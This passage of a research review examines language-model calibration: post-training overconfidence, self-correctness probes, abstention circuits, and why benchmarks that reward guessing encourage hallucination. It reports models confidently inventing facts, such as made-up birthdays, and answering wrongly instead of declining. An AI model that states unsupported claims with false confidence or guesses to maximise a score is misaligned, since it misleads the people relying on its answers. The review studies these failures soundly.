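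Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative comparison was between the base model Mistral-7B and two models derived from it. One had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations with the usual log loss. The other had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

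The theory predicts this, since log loss is a proper scoring rule and the DPO objective is not, but the result covers only one family of models. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Nakkiran and colleagues write more broadly that instruction-tuning procedures break calibration, whereas in the earlier abstract they attributed the problem to reinforcement learning. Their comparison suggests that the choice of loss matters more than whether a model is instruction-tuned.

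### Rewarding right answers makes models surer

Rewarding a model for correct answers can damage its calibration. Suppose one answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. A calibrated model that samples them in those proportions will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the first answer will be right 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards each right answer therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, and its output consistency approaches 1 whatever its accuracy.

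*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with such a reward on mathematics problems. Accuracy improved, average confidence rose throughout, and the measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, and the test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

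*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tests whether the same kind of training could restore calibration by favouring responses with more suitable confidence. It sampled many responses from three smaller Qwen3 models and measured the probability of the final answer token. That probability was high in nearly all the samples, since once the reasoning has concluded "B", the token B is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The reward therefore had no better-calibrated responses to reinforce.

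*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found exceptions to this pattern when it compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter on every question, but the Mistral models mostly did not. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated their probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out and were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. The Qwen3 result seems at odds with the previous experiment, though the tasks and prompts were different. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the differences between models, but they had no access to the details of those methods.

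Overconfidence in post-trained models has other possible causes besides the reward for correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in post-training, which predict what people will prefer, give higher scores to confident responses, even wrong ones. They also found that post-trained models assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared in the assistant's message than when the same answer appeared in the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence.

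### When reasoning makes a model underconfident

In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but became underconfident when they used chain-of-thought reasoning. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 end in various errors, the confidence is only 0.6 even though the most common answer is correct.

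If the most common answer is right on 98% of such problems, raising its probability to 98% would lower the log loss by 0.42 per problem, about twenty times as much as in the example with 0.7 and 0.6. But to make this adjustment, the model would have to predict, while writing the first line of its working, which number most attempts would reach. It needs the working because it can't predict this.

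Post-trained models with chain-of-thought reasoning were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in either case, but it doesn't predict whether the models will be overconfident or underconfident.

Müller and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and found that the consistency of the final answer was well calibrated even after long reasoning. Stated confidence and two measures based on token probabilities were not. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because their main summary is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when the two don't match. A model that was right 80% of the time at 60% confidence, 90% at 80% and always at 100% would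 have a perfect correlation but be underconfident everywhere below 100%. On multiple-choice questions, they also had the models judge each option separately as correct or not, so the responses could differ in fewer ways. Their results are good evidence that consistency remains informative after reasoning, but weaker evidence that it can be used as a probability.

### Predicting calibration without an answer key

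The theory suggests a test that needs no reference answers, because it only measures whether a model can predict its own responses. For each question, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final answers from 50 of the model's responses. They then added a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to the model and trained it to produce those answers directly from the question. For chain-of-thought responses, this meant predicting the final answer without generating the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out GSM8K questions, they measured how far the adapter's distribution of answers was from the model's actual distribution.

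They did this for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and all three styles of response. The models whose answers the adapter could predict were well calibrated. The large prediction errors and large calibration errors both came from the chain-of-thought responses and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This last case is the most informative because reasoning can't explain it. The other points largely repeat the finding that reasoning breaks calibration, and all fifteen come from one dataset and one family of models.

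Measuring calibration still requires labels, but the probe predicts it by assuming that pretraining left the model no easy gains on this kind of question. Where that assumption is false, the probe could mislead. A model that confidently repeats a popular myth can predict its own answer perfectly and still be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to see miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but they didn't test it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested large base models on it and found them well calibrated when the questions included lettered options, so the risk of miscalibration may depend on the format.

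### Did the model have a signal of correctness?

One reading of these findings is that calibration emerges without any training aimed at self-assessment. During pretraining, nobody samples the model's answers, grades them or asks how sure it is. The loss is not defined in terms of meanings, yet the frequencies of meanings in the model's sampled answers are calibrated, even in small models and on thousands of questions that the developers never asked the model. This is evidence that self-assessment does not require practice at judging one's own answers, since base models would otherwise be bad at it.

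On the other reading, every token of the training text is a label. The model predicts the next token, the text shows the actual one, and the slope for the predicted token is confidence minus correctness, as it is for a photograph labeled "cat". Pretraining therefore supplies a signal of correctness, as defined earlier, trillions of times. Developers use another such signal when they stop training once the held-out loss begins to rise. The proof also depends on a signal of correctness, because the loss that an adjustment would lower is the loss on reference answers. Without those answers, the argument gives no reason for confidence to match accuracy.

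The second reading is right that base models are not an example of calibration without a signal of correctness. The first is right that the signal doesn't have to be about the model's own answers, and that a token-level signal can be enough to calibrate confidence in the meaning of an answer. This is a substantial finding because it means that self-assessment of this kind needs no separate training.

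The next-token training signal reflects what people wrote, which is not always true. If most passages named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model would minimize its loss by putting most of the probability on Sydney. It would be calibrated as a predictor of text but wrong about the capital. Semantic calibration on trivia questions therefore depends on the training text being mostly accurate about trivia.

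The damage from post-training also complicates the second reading. A reward for right answers is also a signal of correctness, and a more direct one, yet it tends to make models overconfident. Calibration seems to depend on the signal entering through a proper scoring rule.

### Calibrated, but unable to say so

Semantic confidence depends on how well many responses agree, so someone who sees only one answer can't tell whether the other 49 would have matched it. They can ask the model how sure it is, but a base model may answer that question poorly even if it is calibrated.

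Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six base models each MMLU option in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct, as a percentage. The ECE of these stated confidences ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. For Llama 3.1 70B, they also measured the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the option was correct. This probability had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.10. The stated percentages had an ECE of 0.17 and a Brier score of 0.14, so they were still informative but exaggerated or distorted the model's judgement.

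Gemma 3 27B did much worse. When choosing between letters, it was right 73% of the time with an ECE of 0.10, but its stated percentages had an ECE of 0.52 and a Brier score of 0.45. A model that wrote "77%" for every option would score about the same (0.52 and 0.46), because only one option in four is correct.

Pretraining gives little reason to expect a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy. When a percentage follows an answer in the training text, it usually expresses how sure the writer was. Log loss rewards the model for predicting that percentage, which has no connection to how often the model itself is wrong.

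## Can a language model tell which of its own answers are right?

Checking how well fifty sampled answers agree is slow, and the confidence percentages that base models generate are often badly off. Researchers have therefore looked for confidence estimates that need only a single pass over the question, or over the question and one answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced two measures that most later work builds on. P(True) is the estimated probability that a particular answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives any answer. Prompting is enough to get P(True), but P(IK) required training on graded answers.

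### Judging an answer and judging a question

To get P(True), researchers have the model answer a question, then show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "A". The prompt doesn't identify the answer as the model's own.

With no examples in the prompt, base models of up to 52 billion parameters were poorly calibrated and typically gave their answers a P(True) near 0.5. Adding example answers labeled true or false made the models reasonably well calibrated but improved the AUROC less. This suggests that the models could already rank their answers to some extent, and that the examples mostly helped them turn the ranking into calibrated probabilities. The labels are a small signal of correctness, even though they don't change the models' weights.

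Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was right also helped. If four of its five attempts at a sum come to 37, the model can see that 37 is its usual answer. The gain was clear on questions with short answers, such as trivia and arithmetic, and smaller on computer programs and long solutions to word problems.

P(IK) is the language-model counterpart of the error predictors described earlier. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and graded them. They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network with log loss to predict the grades from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers to a question were right, the best prediction was two thirds. P(IK) therefore estimates a success rate, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. For example, a model that picked at random when asked to name a composite number between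 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time.

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's results on other tasks. The last two columns come from a version trained on the first four tasks together, so GSM8K's word problems were new to both versions.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
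|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The ability to rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly seems to carry over to new tasks better than calibration does. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was not much better than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. On story completion, it predicted low probabilities for nearly every question, and its Brier score was much worse than 0.25. Training on more tasks improved the GSM8K scores, but it also changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

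P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions had come without any. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. A predictor that had only memorised which topics were hard would not have shown this increase.

### A thousand graded answers

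*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning, testing both on a version of MMLU without the answer options. Another language model graded the answers. With prompting alone, neither P(True) nor stated percentages became better calibrated as the models became more accurate, and their AUROC rose only slightly. The best prompted model was still far worse than the weakest fine-tuned one at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

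Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers beat the simpler methods and worked nearly as well as using 20,000. Which part of the system was trained mattered more. For multiple-choice questions, it was good enough to train a probe, a small network that takes the model's frozen final layer as input. For open-ended questions, Kapoor and colleagues also had to adjust the model's internal features with a LoRA adapter. They penalised the adapted model for drifting from the original model's predictions. This cut the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

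Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, help to show what a probe adds. They trained classifiers on the activations (internal signals) of six models to predict whether an output was correct. On MMLU, the SmoothECE fell from 0.17 for the models' raw confidence to 0.07. But a curve fitted to the raw confidence, with no access to the activations, also reached 0.07. The difference appeared in a second score, which rates the resulting decisions to trust or reject an output at every possible threshold, with 1 for perfect decisions:

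| | Raw confidence | Fitted curve | Probe on late activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calling software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Summarising scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On tool calls, the fitted curve had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.02 against 0.07) but led to worse decisions. The activations held extra information about which outputs were right, except on summaries, where the probe did no better than the curve.

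A probe's number is of little use to someone who only reads the model's text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model to write a calibrated percentage after its answer. They take the probabilities $q_0, \dots, q_{100}$ that the model gives to writing each number from 0 to 100, and use the loss

$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose that the answer is right with probability $\eta$. By the same algebra as for the Brier score, the expected loss is

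$$\sum_i q_i \left(\frac{i}{100} - \eta\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from $\eta$, so it is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest $\eta$. If $\eta$ is two thirds, the best number to write is 67.

The method needs a grade, $y$, for every training answer, though Li and colleagues stress that it needs no target confidences. They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and measured the ECE on it and on four other datasets.

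| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other four, before | Other four, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Llama and Ministral improve greatly, and much of the improvement carries over to kinds of question they hadn't trained on. After training, both were worst calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Qwen remained badly miscalibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on, since training with a proper loss may not reach the loss's minimum.

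### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A network trained on labels showing which of its answers were correct might be using information about its own state. Or it might only be learning which questions are hard or which answers are false, which another model could learn equally well.

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much a predictor can learn from the questions alone. They kept the grades but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect ones, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting predictor did about as well as a frozen probe, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Recognising hard topics therefore explains much, but not all, of how well such predictors perform. They also found that Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at ranking LLaMA-2's own answers.

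Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the comparison in both directions for several pairs of models. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own correctness on MMLU and, separately, the other's. In one condition the predictor saw only the question, as with P(IK). In the other it also saw the answer, as with P(True). These are the AUROCs for the largest pair:

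| Predictor | Qwen's correctness, question only | Llama's correctness, question only | Qwen's correctness, with answer | Llama's correctness, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted correctness better than Llama in every column, including the two for Llama's own answers. Where the predictors could see the answers, Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its greater knowledge of the subjects. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. That conclusion is right for the purpose of choosing a predictor, because a stronger model is a better choice than the model that wrote the answer.

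The table is still consistent with a small amount of self-knowledge. When the predictors saw only the question, Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's for predicting Qwen's correctness, but only 0.006 higher for predicting Llama's. If Qwen's lead came only from general ability, the two gaps should be about equal. In the two smaller pairs for which Xiao and colleagues give these AUROCs, the better predictor also had a larger lead when predicting its own correctness. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports a similar result for two 12-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text. On questions that only one of the two got right, each model gave a P(IK) about six percentage points higher to those it could answer itself. These differences are all small. AUROC gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 could be noise, because two of Xiao and colleagues' runs of the same set-up,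 in which Qwen2.5-7B predicted its own correctness, gave 0.719 and 0.730.

The pattern reversed once the predictors were given the answers. Qwen led by 0.054 on its own answers and by 0.087 on Llama's, so each model was relatively worse at judging its own. This makes sense if the error that produces a model's wrong answer also tends to make it judge that answer correct, since another model may not share the error.

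Because models lack privileged knowledge of their own correctness, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict correctness for eight models, using graded answers from all of them. On MMLU, its average AUROC across the eight was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for specialist predictors, each trained on one model's answers. The general predictor had eight times as many graded answers to learn from as each specialist, which probably accounts for some of the gain. It also worked for Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers it was not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.853 for a specialist.

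The general predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a specialist trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with the specialist's 0.023. Fitting a correction on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered its ECE to 0.031. As with P(IK), the ranking carried over, but restoring calibration required graded answers from the new dataset.

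### Solve or delegate

So far the predictor and the answering model have mostly been separate networks, or separate copies of one network. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model that decides whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. This creates a new difficulty, because training a model to assess its ability can change that ability.

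The researchers sampled five answers to each problem from the original model. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were right. They then trained the model to predict, before answering, whether a problem was solvable. After training, they sampled new answers and checked the model's predictions against which problems it could now solve.

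Fine-tuning on the bare labels left six models with, on average, only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever its decision matched the label, preserved the original performance almost exactly. It also gave better decisions in most cases. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, decision quality rose from 0.51 to 0.80, measured by macro F1, which gives both decisions equal weight.

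Attempting the right number of problems was much easier than choosing the right ones. A version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on explanations written by a stronger model chose to attempt 82.4% of problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct, whereas attempting every problem would have made 81.8% correct.

A method without any such training came close to the best result. It sampled five answers from Qwen3-4B, checked how well they agreed, and scored 0.78, against 0.80 for the trained model. The trained model needs less compute because it decides before working out any solutions. But the scores are close enough that a network trained on its own grades may largely be learning to estimate its output consistency, that is, how concentrated its answers are on one option.

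### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this directly on ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro (mostly academic subjects) and their own arithmetic questions, each in four-option and ten-option versions, and the medical set MedMCQA, with four options.

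Each dataset was split by topic, so no category appeared in both training and test. The test topics were computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin for MedMCQA. The arithmetic categories were much more similar to one another. The test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, such as 4,821 × 7, while the training questions covered addition, subtraction and longer multiplications.

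The models picked an option directly, without reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option. They define a model's accuracy on one question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. The correct answer doesn't enter into it.

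For each model and question set, Yax and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and a linear probe on the final layer to predict the model's accuracy from the question and its options, using squared error as the loss. On the test topics, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the model's accuracy averaged 0.73. Before training, the confidence percentages that the models wrote out had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy.

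The 0.04 comes from written percentages and the 0.73 from a probe reading internal activations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of no longer asking for the confidence in words. Yax and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that an untrained probe would produce arbitrary numbers. A probe on the frozen model, like the one Kapoor and colleagues used, would have been a closer comparison. The prompts also disadvantaged the instruction-tuned models by leaving out the chat format and giving no examples.

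#### The U-shaped plot

Yax and colleagues plotted Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence against its accuracy on the medical test questions, and the points formed a U. Confidence was high on questions the model nearly always got right, lower on those it sometimes got right, and high again on many it nearly always got wrong.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, and its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not. If the model gives all four options equal probability, its consistency is 0 and its accuracy is 0.25. A plot of consistency against accuracy is therefore a U, high at both ends and lowest at an accuracy of 0.25, and any confidence that rises with consistency has the same shape.

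The left arm of the U consists of confident errors, questions on which the model reliably picks the same wrong option. Confidence that follows consistency can't distinguish these from correct answers, but it can still be calibrated. If the favoured option is correct on 80% of the questions with a consistency of 0.88, average accuracy on them is about 0.78. A probe given only the consistency minimises its squared error by outputting 0.78 for all of them, which is right on average but much too high for every confident error. Reliance on consistency also explains why Qwen's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the level of chance. When a model does better than guessing, its accuracy rises with consistency on average, so calibrated confidence is about 25% even at the lowest consistency.

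For Qwen on the medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On four-option arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with consistency was higher by 0.12 on MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, and the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27 on arithmetic.

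#### Distance from the training questions

Yax and colleagues argue that whether a model's confidence follows accuracy or consistency depends on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. When they gave the arithmetic-trained models questions from MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models' confidence followed consistency instead. The confidence of models trained on those two collections followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. They also measured how far each test question was from the 100 most similar training questions. The further away it was, the closer the confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

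That correlation leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. It may also partly reflect a difference between arithmetic and everything else, since arithmetic had the most similar training and test questions. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network instead, confidence no longer followed accuracy closely on arithmetic, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07.

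The middle-layer probe still followed consistency on the other subjects, which rules out that the original probe was simply picking up the answer probabilities as they formed in the last layer. In training on MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, confidence also followed consistency at first. Later, as the models learned their own results on particular questions, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the test topics.

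Yax and colleagues call following consistency first-person metacognition, because the network reads a property of its own state. They liken following accuracy to the knowledge an observer gains by seeing how the model does on various topics. This comparison doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result. All the test questions there were of one kind, and knowing only the model's average on that kind would give every question the same confidence, which can't produce a correlation of 0.99. The probe must have picked up something about individual questions. One explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that the adapted network may have become better at arithmetic itself by training on 108,000 arithmetic questions, and so could tell when the original model's favourite option was wrong.

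On topics unlike the training questions, probes trained on thousands of graded answers measured the consistency of the model's answers, which anyone can compute from its outputs without grades. A model that has learned a false claim may be as confident in it as in a true one, so its internal state may contain no signal of which is true. Grades may still be needed to convert consistency into the right probability, but the study doesn't show whether the confidences were calibrated on new topics, because it reports correlations, which ignore the scale of the numbers.

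Yax and colleagues see a parallel in people. They cite an experiment in which participants' confidence in their visual judgements followed their self-consistency (the chance that they would give the same answer again) more closely than their accuracy. Self-consistency in this sense is related to how concentrated a model's probabilities are, but is not the same thing.

### Circuits for answering and abstaining

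A network may contain a useful signal of doubt and still give an answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that familiarity with a name can switch off a language model's default refusal to answer. The model may then make up a fact it doesn't know, such as the birthplace of a chemist whose name it recognises.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers. They studied ten instruction-tuned models on questions with no known answer and on questions whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. Just before the model wrote its first token, they measured the margin between the largest logit among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and the largest among tokens that begin an expression of ignorance, such as "Unsure". A positive margin predicts an answer, and the sign of the margin matched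 what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates or to close them all, and kept the components whose gates resisted, typically about 5% of those in a model. Components that promoted an answer tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention, which often did not reverse the margin that had already built up.

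This suggests that the network's signal of doubt arrives late and is too weak, but a test by Nguyen and colleagues counts against that simple explanation. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered. This may be because of how the gates are trained. A gate stays closed if its component raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues class those components as abstention-promoting, so amplifying them should not be expected to make the models abstain on unanswerable questions.

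The components carry information that the final margin loses. A small network trained on their activations chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the margin, and made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. Its training labels recorded whether each question could be answered, not whether the model's answer was right. It can therefore learn to detect unanswerable questions, but the labels don't train it to abstain when the model is confidently wrong about an answerable one.

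## Why do language models guess, and can rewards teach them to abstain?

Language models often answer questions they should decline. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Its three answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame both stages of training. Pretraining leads a model to make claims about facts it could not have learned, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing.

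### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that its training text doesn't mention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, estimate how often a model will be asked for such a birthday. They use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays it mentions only once, about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays it never mentions.

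A base model that imitates its training text will give dates for these people about as often as the text does. It has no reason to prefer any of the 365 dates, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The theorem says that, with 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

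Here $s$ is the share of facts seen once, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and $N$ is the number of training examples. $\delta$ is the crude kind of miscalibration described earlier, the difference between the total probability of likely strings under the model and in the text. The bound is weak unless $N$ is very large. With $s = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0$, it guarantees nothing for 10,000 examples, an error rate of at least 8% for a million, and at least 18% for a hundred million.

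A model's output can't depend on an answer it has never seen, so the proof can treat the true date as if it were picked at random after training. The model's probabilities then classify true and false statements no better than a coin toss, no matter which dates it gives high probability. Kalai and colleagues also prove that if $\delta$ is small and wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which its probabilities misclassify statements. The misclassification rate on unseen birthdays is one half, so nearly every answer is wrong.

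Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. But they often invent references to books and articles, even though real titles also tend to appear in the text more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a model no longer resembles the training text, which makes $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that models that don't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, but this refers to calibration in predicting text. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has the right confidence in each one. It could decline to answer whenever its confidence is that low and still be calibrated about its answers. In its summary of the work,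 OpenAI accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models count right answers and give nothing for "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average, while declining earns zero, so a model should always guess to maximise its score. Developers use these scores to choose training data, algorithms and models, which can favour guessing even if nobody intends it.

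Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a wrong guess may still score higher than admitting ignorance.

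Accuracy can hide large differences in how often models are wrong. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on only 16.0% but wrong on just 20.8%, because it declined most of the questions. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. If right answers scored 1, wrong answers −1 and declined questions 0, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56, although a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

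### Telling the model what an error costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)L$$

on average. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, set $L = t/(1-t)$. The expected score becomes

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule with $t = 1 - d$.

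Penalizing errors is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that tests should state the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. Without a stated penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under all of them, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

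In February 2026 they tested whether this would change which methods developers adopt. They used a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice, compares its answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. The table shows average SimpleQA scores without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Accuracy, rubric states no penalty | Score, rubric states a penalty of 1 |
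|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, the check lowered every model's score. With open rubrics, it raised every score, whether or not errors were penalized. In the middle column, where errors carry no penalty, declining to answer has no benefit, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains of one or two points there come from choosing between answers rather than from abstaining.

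In all cases but one, the models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. Without a stated rubric, their behaviour varied more than their accuracy suggests. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and was wrong on 30%, while GPT-5 declined 7% and was wrong on 44%.

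A later OpenAI model still guessed heavily. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy any model had reached on the test. But on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining. It therefore got about 38% of all questions wrong, which would give an average score of about −0.6 per question with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer.

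### A reward for accurate confidence

Changing the reward in reinforcement learning affects training more directly than changing the tests. Suppose a model writes an answer and then a confidence $q$, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is $p$, the probability that the answer is right, whatever the value of $q$. The reward therefore signals whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't train the model to state a confidence that matches $p$.

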